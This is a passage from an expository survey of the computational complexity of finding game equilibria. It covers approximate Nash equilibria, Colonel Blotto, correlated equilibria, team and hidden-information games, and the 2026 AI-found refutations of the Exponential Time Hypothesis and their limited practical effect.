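An approximate equilibrium is enough for many purposes. Chen and colleagues proved that finding one in a two-player game remains PPAD-complete when ε shrinks as the game grows, for example as 1/*n* in a game with *n* actions per player. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both *n* and 1/ε is therefore unlikely to exist. The result does not cover a fixed ε, such as 0.1.

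Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found the best general method for a fixed ε in 2003. In their proof, they draw *k* actions at random from each player's mixed strategy in an exact equilibrium and have each player mix evenly over its own draws. About (log *n*)/ε² draws are enough for every action to earn nearly the same against the sample as against the original strategy. Some ε-approximate equilibrium therefore uses only that many actions per player, and a program can find it by trying every possible sample. This takes about *n* to the power (log *n*)/ε² steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This growth is *quasipolynomial*, meaning faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential.

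The method can still be hopeless in practice. With 1,000 actions, ε = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, it would try about 10²⁰⁷² samples, while trying every pair of sets of actions would take only about 10⁶⁰² attempts. Sampling becomes faster only above roughly 5,000 actions.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that quasipolynomial time is close to the best possible for some fixed ε. His proof assumes PPAD-ETH, an unproved conjecture that End-of-the-Line takes roughly exponential time in the worst case. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, had derived a similar bound from another conjecture, and their construction shows why the growth is quasipolynomial. They start with a game between two sides of *n* players each, in which every player has two actions. They divide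 each side into blocks of √*n* players and replace the side with a single player, who chooses one block and an action for everybody in it. For *n* = 100, this player has 10 blocks with 1,024 arrangements each, or 10,240 actions. In general, the number of actions *N* is about 2^√*n*, so *N*^(log₂ *N*) is about 2ⁿ. If solving the original game takes about 2ⁿ steps, solving the two-player game must take about *N*^(log₂ *N*).

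Rubinstein's theorem shows that some such ε exists, but does not rule out fast methods at larger values. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best guarantees so far. The figure for ten players follows from a known way of extending a method to one more player.

| Games | Best ε in polynomial time | Values of ε known to be hard, under standard assumptions |
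|---|---|---|
| Two players | about 0.31 | some fixed ε |
| Three players | about 0.5 | some fixed ε |
| Ten players | about 0.89 | some fixed ε |
| Two actions each, payoffs depend on a few neighbours | 0.5 | every ε below 0.5 |
| Any fixed number of players | no single ε below 1 | every ε below 1, for enough players |

The two-player figure has fallen slowly, from about 0.34 in 2007 to 1/3 in 2023 and 0.31 in 2026, but remains a weak guarantee. Payoffs in the depot game span a range of 3, so at ε = 0.31 a player could give up 0.93 a night, more than the 3/4 the whole game is worth to the raider. If accuracy is instead measured relative to the payoff of a player's best response, computing an equilibrium to even a fixed accuracy is PPAD-hard for two players.

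The limit of 0.5 in the fourth row is exact. It applies to *graphical games*, which are many-player games where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. A player who tosses a fair coin between two actions earns the average of their payoffs. The better action can beat the worse by at most 1, so it can beat the average by at most 1/2. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved that guaranteeing a smaller gap is PPAD-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it in all of these games unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

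The last row is the new result of Deng and colleagues. Any strategies at all form a 1-approximate equilibrium, since no player can gain more than the full range of payoffs. Researchers had wondered whether some fixed value below 1 might be within reach for every number of players. Deng and colleagues show that it is not, if PPAD-ETH holds. (They add that the recent claims of faster algorithms for 3-SAT do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH.)

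The proof turns a game that is hard to solve accurately into a larger game that is hard to solve even roughly. Each player of the larger game submits a list, and each entry in the list names one action for every player of the original game. A filter then works through the entries in rounds. In each round, it cuts the weight of lists whose current entry would do badly against the rest, until the total weight has fallen by a fixed fraction. A player earns 1 if its list's weight is never cut, and 0 otherwise.

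If the filter removes a tenth of the weight each round, the average payoff is below 1% after 44 rounds, however people play. But if the submitted entries are far from an equilibrium of the original game, there are always enough poor ones for the filter to remove, so a player who submitted the best entry in every round would almost certainly survive and earn nearly 1. In that case, nearly all the players could gain almost the full range of payoffs by switching. Even a very crude equilibrium of the larger game therefore gives an accurate one of the original. The result also holds if a fixed share of the players, such as half, could gain any amount by switching.

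The number of players needed depends on ε. At ε = 0.9, at least 11 are needed, because fast methods already reach 0.89 with ten. The hard games still have quasipolynomial algorithms. The result doesn't change what is known about two-player games, where a gap remains between Rubinstein's unspecified ε and 0.31.

### Dividing forces among battlefields

Game theorists have studied Colonel Blotto, a military example, since 1921. Each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, and in the classic version whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. With 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, a player has about 4 trillion possible divisions. Polynomial-time algorithms can nonetheless find an equilibrium of the two-player zero-sum game. Payoffs add up across battlefields, so expected payoffs depend only on how likely each player is to send each number of soldiers to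 each battlefield, which takes 1,010 probabilities per player to describe.

*The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) shows that this advantage can disappear when the two sides value outcomes differently. Finding an accurate equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, even with just two battlefields. This holds even when sending more soldiers never hurts the side that sends them and the payoff on a battlefield changes at only a few thresholds. The problem becomes easy again if the sum of the two sides' payoffs has a sufficiently simple mathematical structure.

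When several players value the battlefields differently, the difficulty of finding an equilibrium can depend on how ties are resolved. If every player tied for the most soldiers on a battlefield receives its full value, an algorithm can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time, and the players do not need to randomise. If tied players split the value equally, the problem is PPAD-complete with only five players. In concurrent work, Bichler and Ghosh proved hardness under equal splitting even when each player has only three soldiers to place, but in their proof the number of players grows with the size of the problem.

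These results have little bearing on an ordinary war between two sides that want opposite things, because it falls under the easy case. The hard cases require partly shared interests or more than two independent players. The results also concern accurate equilibria, where the allowed error shrinks as the game grows, so Pollatos and Kontogiannis leave open whether a rough equilibrium would be hard to find with five players.

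### Correlated equilibria in richer games

Blotto players and drivers choosing routes through a city have far more strategies than a computer can list, so a linear program with one unknown for each combination of strategies is impractical. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that computing an accurate correlated equilibrium can then be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem covers *polytope games*, where each player chooses a point from a region bounded by linear limits, such as the set of all ways to divide a budget.

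The proof replaces Brouwer's fixed point with a *fixed set*, a finite group of points in which each is an average of the places where the function sends members of the group. For example, three points that a rotation moves around a circle form a fixed set, although none of them stays still. Such a cycle still gives a nearly fixed point if the function is slowed down so that each point moves only a small fraction α of the way to its destination. A cycle of *k* points then fits into a region about *k*α wide. Points this close together move almost alike, but their movements around the cycle must cancel out, so each point must be nearly fixed under the original function. Anagnostides and colleagues extend this idea to all fixed sets by running the function at several speeds at once.

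Anagnostides and colleagues' hardness result applies only when the answer must be both accurate and reasonably short. If an error of ε is acceptable and the answer may list about 1/ε points, a program can find a fixed set by applying the function repeatedly and recording the points it produces. For polytope games, they prove hardness outright only at extremely fine accuracy. At coarser accuracy, the result depends on a conjecture. OpenAI recently claimed to have proved it, but they decline to rely on that proof until human experts have checked it.

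Finding a correlated equilibrium is also hard when what one player may do depends on what the others do, as when companies draw on a common supply. Bernasconi and colleagues show that the problem is then PPAD-complete even with two players. Weaker versions of correlated equilibrium remain easy to compute in many games. In Blotto, for instance, an algorithm can efficiently approximate a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear its recommendation. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) lists games like poker, in which players move in turn and see only part of what has happened, as a major case that is still open.

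## What do more players and hidden information add?

Computing an equilibrium can be hard even when there are only two players and all payoffs are known. Adding players makes the game's description longer, and hidden information gives each player more situations to plan for. The difficulty each new coalition member adds for a planner depends on how the members affect one another and how long play can last.

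### Describing a game with many players

If *n* players have two actions each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of actions. A full table lists each player's payoff for every combination, which takes 10,240 numbers for ten players and about 10³² for a hundred. No planner could read the larger table, so theorists study large games that have shorter descriptions.

| Description | What a player's payoff depends on | Numbers needed for 30 players |
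|---|---|---|
| Full table | everyone's action | about 32 billion |
| Polymatrix game | the sum of separate two-player games, one against each other player | 3,480 |
| Anonymous game | the player's own action and how many others chose each action | 1,800 |
| Graphical game | the player's own action and those of a few neighbours (here three) | 480 |

Theorists count an algorithm for graphical games as fast if its running time is polynomial in the size of the short description, which here is 480 numbers. A method that works through the full table would take some 32 billion steps on the same game. Theorists don't expect to find a fast algorithm for graphical games in general. Babichenko and Rubinstein report in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) that, for some fixed ε, finding an approximate equilibrium of a graphical game remains hard even when the game is also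 polymatrix.

Approximate equilibria are easier to find in anonymous games, where players care how many others choose each action but not who they are. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that if ε and the number of actions are fixed, a program can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of players. For example, commuters choosing between two roads are playing an anonymous game if they care only about the traffic on each. A thousand more commuters would make the problem only slightly harder, but a thousand people with particular friends and rivals could make it much harder. A coalition therefore gains little protection from its size if its members respond mainly to overall numbers.

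### Planning for what a player might see

Suppose the raider and the guard from the depot game meet on five nights, and after each raid the raider learns where the guard was. Each night can turn out in four ways, so the raider may face 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 different situations. A strategy is a choice of one of the two depots for each situation, so there are 2³⁴¹ strategies, or about 10¹⁰². If the raider also receives one of ten private tips before the first night, there are 3,410 situations and about 10¹⁰²⁶ strategies.

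A planner does not have to list all these strategies. In the 1990s, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed the *sequence form*, which works whenever players have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never forget what they have seen or done. It gives a weight to each sequence of the raider's own choices. Let *x*(N) be the probability that the raider goes north on the first night, and *x*(N, *g*, S) the probability that it would go north and then, after finding the guard at *g*, go south. The weights must satisfy

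*x*(N) + *x*(S) = 1 and *x*(N, *g*, N) + *x*(N, *g*, S) = *x*(N),

with similar conditions for each later night. Against any fixed strategy of the guard, the raider's expected payoff is a weighted sum of these unknowns, so finding the maximin value is again a linear program. For five nights without tips, it needs 682 weights in place of 10¹⁰² strategies.

The sequence form solves any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in time polynomial in its *game tree*, which lists every possible course of play. But the tree itself grows exponentially with the length of the game. Over thirty nights, the raider could face about 4 × 10¹⁷ situations. (This raider could ignore the past and go north one night in four, but only because nothing carries over from one night to the next.)

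Published sizes for familiar games vary enormously. Bowling and colleagues (2015) counted about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points in two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and solved it almost exactly. The no-limit version, where players choose how much to bet, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Perolat and colleagues (2022) put the game tree of Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, at about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. In Diplomacy, seven players write orders in secret and reveal them together. Anthony and colleagues (2020) estimate that a single turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of orders.

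### Games given by their rules

Stratego has short rules, but its game tree is too large to store on any computer. Theorists therefore also measure difficulty relative to the length of the rules and the starting position. The results depend heavily on how long play can last, and in some cases the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can always give the right answer, however long it runs.

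| Who plays | Length of play | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Two players who see everything | no limit | exponential time |
| Two players, with private information | no limit | doubly exponential time |
| Two teammates who see different things, against an opponent | no limit | undecidable |
| The same team and opponent | polynomially many moves | NEXP-complete |
| One agent that sees part of a chance-driven world | no limit | undecidable |
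| Two opposing teams in such a world | at most the size of the description | harder still than NEXP, as far as anyone knows |

The first four rows concern a *forced win*, a strategy that guarantees a win whatever the other side does. *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) explains how to look for one. If a position consists of *n* binary digits, there are up to 2ⁿ positions. When everything is visible, a program can mark the positions that are already won, then those from which the player can reach a marked position, and so on.

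When players have private information, a player may not know the current position, so the program must track the set of positions still possible. Ten binary digits can describe 1,024 positions, which form about 10³⁰⁸ different sets. Reif proved in 1979 that no method can avoid this second exponential in general.

Reif and Peterson also show that neither the number of opponents nor what they know makes a difference in itself. A forced win has to succeed even if the opponents guess everything correctly, so a single opponent who sees everything can replace them all. Extra opponents matter only if they make the positions or the rules longer to describe.

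Adding teammates increases the difficulty much more. Suppose a team's members can be ranked so that each one sees everything the next one down sees. According to Peterson, Reif and Azhar's *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games*, each additional group of members with the same information then adds another level of exponentiation to the time needed. If two teammates each see something the other doesn't, the problem can become undecidable, even with a fixed number of positions.

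*Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) describes a simple game of this kind, with two teammates against one opponent. A machine has a fixed list of states, some of which are wins for the team and some for the opponent. In each round, the opponent looks at the state and enters two bits. The first teammate sees only the first bit and enters a bit in reply, and the second teammate does the same with the second bit. These four bits determine the machine's next state.

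No algorithm can analyse even this small machine, because each teammate may have to take an unlimited history into account. As in the tiling proof, one can test whether two separated people are working from the same hidden record. Each teammate must recite, symbol by symbol, the complete run of some computer program, written as a series of snapshots of its memory. The opponent's bits signal when each teammate should continue, so neither knows how far the other has got.

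When both are at the same place, their symbols must match. When one is exactly one snapshot ahead, its snapshot must follow from the other's by one step of the program. The machine can check both conditions while storing only a few symbols. The team wins if it reaches the end of the record without a mistake, and it can guarantee this only if the program eventually stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

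Coulombe and Lynch use this game to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a team has a forced win in Team Fortress 2, Super Smash Brothers: Brawl or Mario Kart. For the proof, they build special maps on which the players' routes imitate the machine. Lecture notes from MIT report a conjecture that blind Go played in teams is also undecidable.

Undecidability requires play with no time limit. With a limit of a hundred rounds, each teammate has finitely many strategies, and a program could in principle try them all. This would take impossibly long, because by the last round a teammate might have seen any of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of bits. Since real conflicts end, undecidability adds little to the practical argument, already supported by the results for bounded play, that computational hardness limits outmaneuvering many opponents.

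The same caution applies to the result for a single agent with no opponent. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always tell whether a POMDP has a plan that reaches its goal with more than a given probability, if the plan can be any length. But if future rewards lose a fixed fraction of their value with each step, a planner can get as close as it likes to the best total by planning far enough ahead. If rewards at each step count 90% as much as those one step earlier, everything after the first hundred steps makes up less than 0.003% of the greatest possible total.

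Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007), in *Competition Adds Complexity*, considered two opposing teams whose players each see only part of the world. The game runs for at most as many steps as its description is long. They asked whether one team has a joint strategy with a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. For a team without opponents, this question is NEXP-complete. With an opposing team, it is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, the class of problems that a NEXP algorithm can solve if it gets immediate answers to questions in NP. An algorithm has to find an exponentially long joint strategy and then check that no exponentially long reply defeats it.

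### Games without a last round

In a *stochastic game*, also called a Markov game, all players see the current state. Their actions determine their rewards and the odds of the next state, and later rewards count for less. A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state. Every finite game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, but finding one can be hard even if only one player moves at a time.

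Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players who take turns and see everything. Their hardness proof builds logic circuits out of states. For example, two states can act as a NOT gate. In state *v*, player 1 chooses between a fixed payment, which effectively ends the game, and moving to state *u*. In *u*, player 2 chooses "yes" or "no", and player 1 earns 1 if the choice is yes. Player 1 should therefore move to *u* if player 2 usually says yes, and take the payment if player 2 usually says no. If taking the payment counts as player 1's yes, the answer in *v* is the opposite of the answer in *u*.

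In this proof, a probability of yes below about 5% counts as false, and one above about 93% counts as true. Since play can return to earlier states, the circuits can contain loops, in which each answer depends on the others. A game with a last round has no such loops, so a program can start at the end and work backwards. When each step counts half as much as the one before, Hansen and Nie's proof covers approximate equilibria with ε below about 0.0006, which is much more accurate than many practical purposes require.

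Hansen and Nie construct a three-player game whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is less than a given whole number, a problem not known to be in NP.

Correlation helps less here than in a game played once. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a coarse correlated equilibrium, where players commit in advance to following a mediator, is PPAD-complete to find if it has to be stationary. This holds for two players with two actions each, even if only one player's actions affect the next state. Earlier proofs used games with alternating turns, where coarse correlated equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria. The new proof works without that reduction, so the difficulty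 doesn't come only from the hardness of finding Nash equilibria.

But the mediator can avoid this difficulty by letting its recommendations vary with time. A program can then find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently by working backwards. When one player controls the state, it is also enough to draw a complete set of stationary strategies at random before play starts and have everyone stick to it. A planner would need a special reason to use a fixed rule that ignores both the time and this initial draw.

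The number of players matters more when players see the mediator's whole plan in advance, as drivers would if a traffic coordinator sent them full routes before departure. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, show how seeing the plan can lead a player to break an agreement. In their example, a player can stop and take 1.25 or go on to a second stage, where the mediator picks between outcomes worth 2 and 1 with equal odds. Going on is worth 1.5 on average, but a player who sees in the plan that the outcome will be 1 will stop.

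Their algorithm handles this difficulty by choosing recommendations so that a player can expect nearly the same payoff whichever one they receive. It runs in time *S*·(*AH*/ε)^O(*n*) for *n* players, *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, apart from a factor for the length of the numbers in the input. With two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, *AH*/ε is 200. If the exponent were exactly *n*, (*AH*/ε)^*n* would be 40,000 for two players and about 10²³ for ten. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the computational problem is PPAD-hard for many players, even with two steps, if the mediator draws its recommendations for different states independently, as this algorithm does.

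### Questions and messages

Other theorems limit how quickly anyone can gather the information needed to find an equilibrium, and these limits hold even if P = NP. In one setting, an algorithm does not know the payoffs in advance and must query them for one combination of actions at a time. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of players, even if each player has only two actions and the algorithm may use randomness. His theorem concerns approximate equilibria in which players use only nearly best actions. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) describes later work that extended the bound to ordinary ε-approximate equilibria.

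The bound no longer applies if the planner knows something about how the game is organised. In the 30-player graphical game above, a planner that knew who each player's three neighbours were could learn all 480 payoffs with at most 480 questions. Computing an equilibrium from them might still be hard.

*The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) examines how much players must tell each other if each knows only its own payoffs. It gives a short proof for *pure* equilibria, in which nobody randomises. The proof divides the players into two halves and gives each half a secret list of action combinations. Everyone in a half earns 2 if the combination played is on that half's list. Otherwise, two members of that half play a game in which one wins 1 if their actions match and the other wins 1 if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch.

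A pure equilibrium therefore exists only if some combination is on both lists. In the worst case, checking whether two lists overlap takes one bit of communication for each possible combination, or 2ⁿ bits. Thirty players would need about a billion bits, which would take about 36 million rounds if each player revealed one bit per round by choosing one of two actions. Hart and Mansour also construct a probability distribution over games for which even the average amount of communication is exponential, so the result isn't due only to rare worst cases.

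The size of the players' payoff tables doesn't explain this bound, because Hart and Mansour show that players with equally large tables can reach a correlated equilibrium by exchanging only polynomially many bits. They also prove an exponential bound for mixed equilibria, but *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) points out that the game in that proof has a solution whose probabilities take exponentially long to write down, and that an approximate equilibrium wouldn't need such precision.

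Babichenko and Rubinstein closed this gap in 2016 by proving that, for some fixed ε, reaching an ε-approximate equilibrium among *n* players with two actions each can require the players to exchange at least 2^(ε*n*) bits, even if a share ε of them may do anything. So any process in which players start out knowing only their own payoffs and learn by watching each other can take exponentially many rounds to reach such an equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't give a value for ε. If ε were 0.001, the bound for a thousand players would be only 2 bits.

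These message bounds restrict the group more than they restrict a planner outside it. If the planner already knew everyone's payoffs, it would need no messages. It could also announce an equilibrium, and the players could check it with very little communication.

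## Which hardness results are proved outright, and which rest on assumptions?

Some hardness theorems, including the bounds on queries and messages, need no unproved assumption. Many others assume that a particular problem has no fast algorithm, and would no longer establish hardness if somebody found one. The difference matters for the second premise of the argument under test, that no planner, however capable, can solve the hard problems of strategy, because a capable planner might discover new algorithms, as AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did for 3-SAT in October 2026.

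### Sorting the theorems

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| With no limit on the length of play, no algorithm can always tell whether a team has a forced win | nothing |
| No polynomial-time algorithm plans for every team whose members see different things | nothing |
| Finding an approximate equilibrium can take exponentially many payoff queries or messages | nothing |
| No polynomial-time algorithm plans over a limited horizon for one agent that sees only part of the state | P ≠ PSPACE |
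| No polynomial-time algorithm finds the equilibrium with the highest total payoff | P ≠ NP |
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds an accurate Nash equilibrium | some PPAD problem has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| For some fixed ε, no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of every two-player game | PPAD-ETH |

The assumptions get stronger towards the bottom of the table. If PPAD-ETH is true, so are the other three.

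The hardness result for teams needs no assumption, and its proof uses an argument much like Turing's. Let D be a program that reads the text of another program, *n* symbols long, and runs that program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps. D answers no if the program answers yes, and answers yes otherwise. Suppose some polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as D. If its text were padded with enough blank comments, it would finish within 2ⁿ steps when run on that text, and D would give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that the two always match. So no polynomial-time program can solve the problem that D solves. D runs in exponential time, so this problem is in NEXP, and any instance of it can be rewritten in polynomial time as a planning problem for a team. A polynomial-time planner for teams would therefore give a polynomial-time way to solve D's problem, so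 no such planner can exist.

This argument rules out solving team planning in polynomial time, but it doesn't show that the problem takes doubly exponential time, which Bernstein and colleagues think is likely. If P = NP, single exponential time would be enough.

Nobody has proved outright that the hardest problems in PSPACE, NP and PPAD lack fast algorithms. The evidence for their hardness is mostly that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed.

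The last row needs a stronger assumption than the row above it because a quasipolynomial algorithm exists for every fixed ε. If finding such a rough equilibrium were PPAD-complete, that algorithm would solve every PPAD problem in quasipolynomial time. Rubinstein therefore had to assume that PPAD problems take roughly exponential time, not just more than polynomial time.

### The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026

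PPAD-ETH is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Trying every setting of the variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69*n*). If ETH is true, faster methods may lower the 0.69, but never below *c*.

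OpenAI published an algorithm on 26 October 2026 that would do exactly that. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, one of the company's internal models had found the proof ten days earlier, and OpenAI had checked it the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours after OpenAI. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic's model had also reached its proof on 16 October. Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula in time

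2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)),

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Divided by *n*, this exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but extremely slowly.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle of three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. A program can't count the solutions of each rule separately and multiply, because the rules share switch 2. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − *T*) × switch 2 + *T* × switch 3. At *T* = 0 the rule is unchanged. At *T* = 1 it involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the total follows the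 line 5 − 2*T*. A program that knows the line's height and slope at *T* = 1, which are 3 and −2, can calculate its height at *T* = 0, which is the answer, 5. With larger formulas, the line becomes a complicated curve, and most of the difficulty is in working out its slopes.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and Enter.co reports that the company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. The arrangement drew criticism because OpenAI had picked the reviewers in advance. The day before, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies avoid this practice because it gives some researchers earlier access than others.

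The review was still under way in early December, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), which noted that taking part in it does not amount to certifying the proofs. The Lean check does not replace the review, since people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though one that would still refute ETH.

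In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that ETH is false, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas are their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. Several written proofs and machine checks now agree, so ETH is probably false. Brunner and colleagues already treat it as refuted. Williams, who had doubted it for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

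### Why solvers don't get faster

The O in the running time hides a constant, C, that multiplies the exponent. Dias and Lima, who assume OpenAI's proof is correct, calculate that with C = 2 the guaranteed time falls below 2ⁿ only above about 10³² variables. With C = 3, the threshold is about 10¹²⁶ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also traced the actual constants through the proof of OpenAI's best bound and found that, for formulas with at most a few conditions per variable, the guarantee beats trying every setting only when the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

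Even C = 1 would make little difference at realistic sizes. For a million variables, the exponent would be about 706,000, compared with about 694,000 for the 1985 method, so the older method would still be faster. An algorithm that took *n*³ steps would have an exponent of 60, so the new result is far from showing that P = NP.

A proved bound is only an upper limit on running time, so an algorithm may run faster than its proof shows. But Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reports that below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables the main method in OpenAI's paper is exhaustive search. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best known methods starting at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Improvements to the algorithm lower that threshold to about 2⁴²⁰. The preprint, written with Anthropic's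 own models, also argues that no algorithm of the same general design can beat those methods on 3-SAT as a whole below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. If so, better engineering won't make this approach practical.

The improvement also fails to carry over to some other hard problems, such as those whose solution has to be a connected piece of a network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the natural way to write such a problem as a formula uses about *n* log *n* variables. The extra factor of log *n* is larger than everything the new algorithms save.

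### What happens to PPAD-ETH

None of the theorems in the table above assumes ETH, but PPAD-ETH is a similar assumption about End-of-the-Line, the problem of finding where a path ends. A program can rewrite "this string is the end of a path" as a 3-SAT formula about as long as the successor and predecessor programs together. The new algorithms therefore also solve End-of-the-Line in slightly less than exponential time.

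Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein formulated PPAD-ETH with a minimum running time of 2^(Ω̃(*n*)), where the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than *n* by a factor of some power of log *n*. Deng and colleagues observe that the new algorithms save only factors of this kind, so they don't directly contradict the conjecture. The algorithms would have refuted PPAD-ETH too if it had required 2^(*cn*) steps, as ETH does for 3-SAT. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^0.9) steps would refute PPAD-ETH even as it is stated now.

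Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. They show that many results based on ETH still hold with slightly weaker bounds. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through every point of a planar network takes about 2^√*n* steps, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out doing it in 2^(*n*^0.49). Results that depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent no longer follow. Daniel Lokshtanov told WIRED that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

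The refutation of ETH is a reason for caution about claiming that hardness limits how well a planner can outplan people, however capable the planner is. Researchers had built on ETH for 27 years before two AI systems apparently disproved it on the same day. A planner could in principle disprove any assumption in the lower half of the table, but not the results in the upper half. So far, the discovery has not given any planner a faster way to solve a problem it might actually face.

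### Claims that would make more problems hard

AI systems have also produced proofs in the opposite direction. OpenAI has announced a proof of the *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2015. The conjecture concerns networks of gates, which resemble the small groups of players that do arithmetic in the proof about Nash equilibria. Each gate outputs a number between 0 and 1. An addition gate, for instance, should output the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. Outputs may feed back into earlier gates, so a solver has to find values that satisfy all the gates at once.

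Earlier theorems show that this is hard even if every gate may be slightly off. Anagnostides and colleagues give the precise form of the conjecture, which is that for some fixed γ and τ, it remains PPAD-hard to satisfy at least a share 1 − γ of the gates to within an error τ. The other gates, a small fixed share, may be completely wrong.

If the proof is right, ignoring a few players would not make the planner's problem easy. Deng and colleagues explain that, if the conjecture holds, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that leave almost every player close to a best response, even when each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. But the share of players that the planner may ignore could be tiny. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit thresholds for several versions of the gate problem, and ignoring more gates than the threshold makes the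 problem easy.

OpenAI claims to have proved a strong version of the conjecture, in which rewriting a PPAD problem as a gate network barely lengthens it. The length matters for proving that a problem takes nearly exponential time. If the rewriting squared the length, from *n* to *N* = *n*², a lower bound of 2ⁿ steps on the original problem would become only 2^√*N* on the new one. Other researchers are not yet relying on the proof. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), for example, mentions it but still lists the conjecture as a hypothesis.

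Recent work on PPAD also points towards hardness. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) credits Fleming and colleagues with proving average-case hardness for PPAD, which goes beyond worst-case hardness. They also found that a related problem, where a single path leads steadily uphill, needs only polynomially many queries if the solver can do unlimited computation between them. Any difficulty in that problem must therefore come from computing the answer, not from gathering information.

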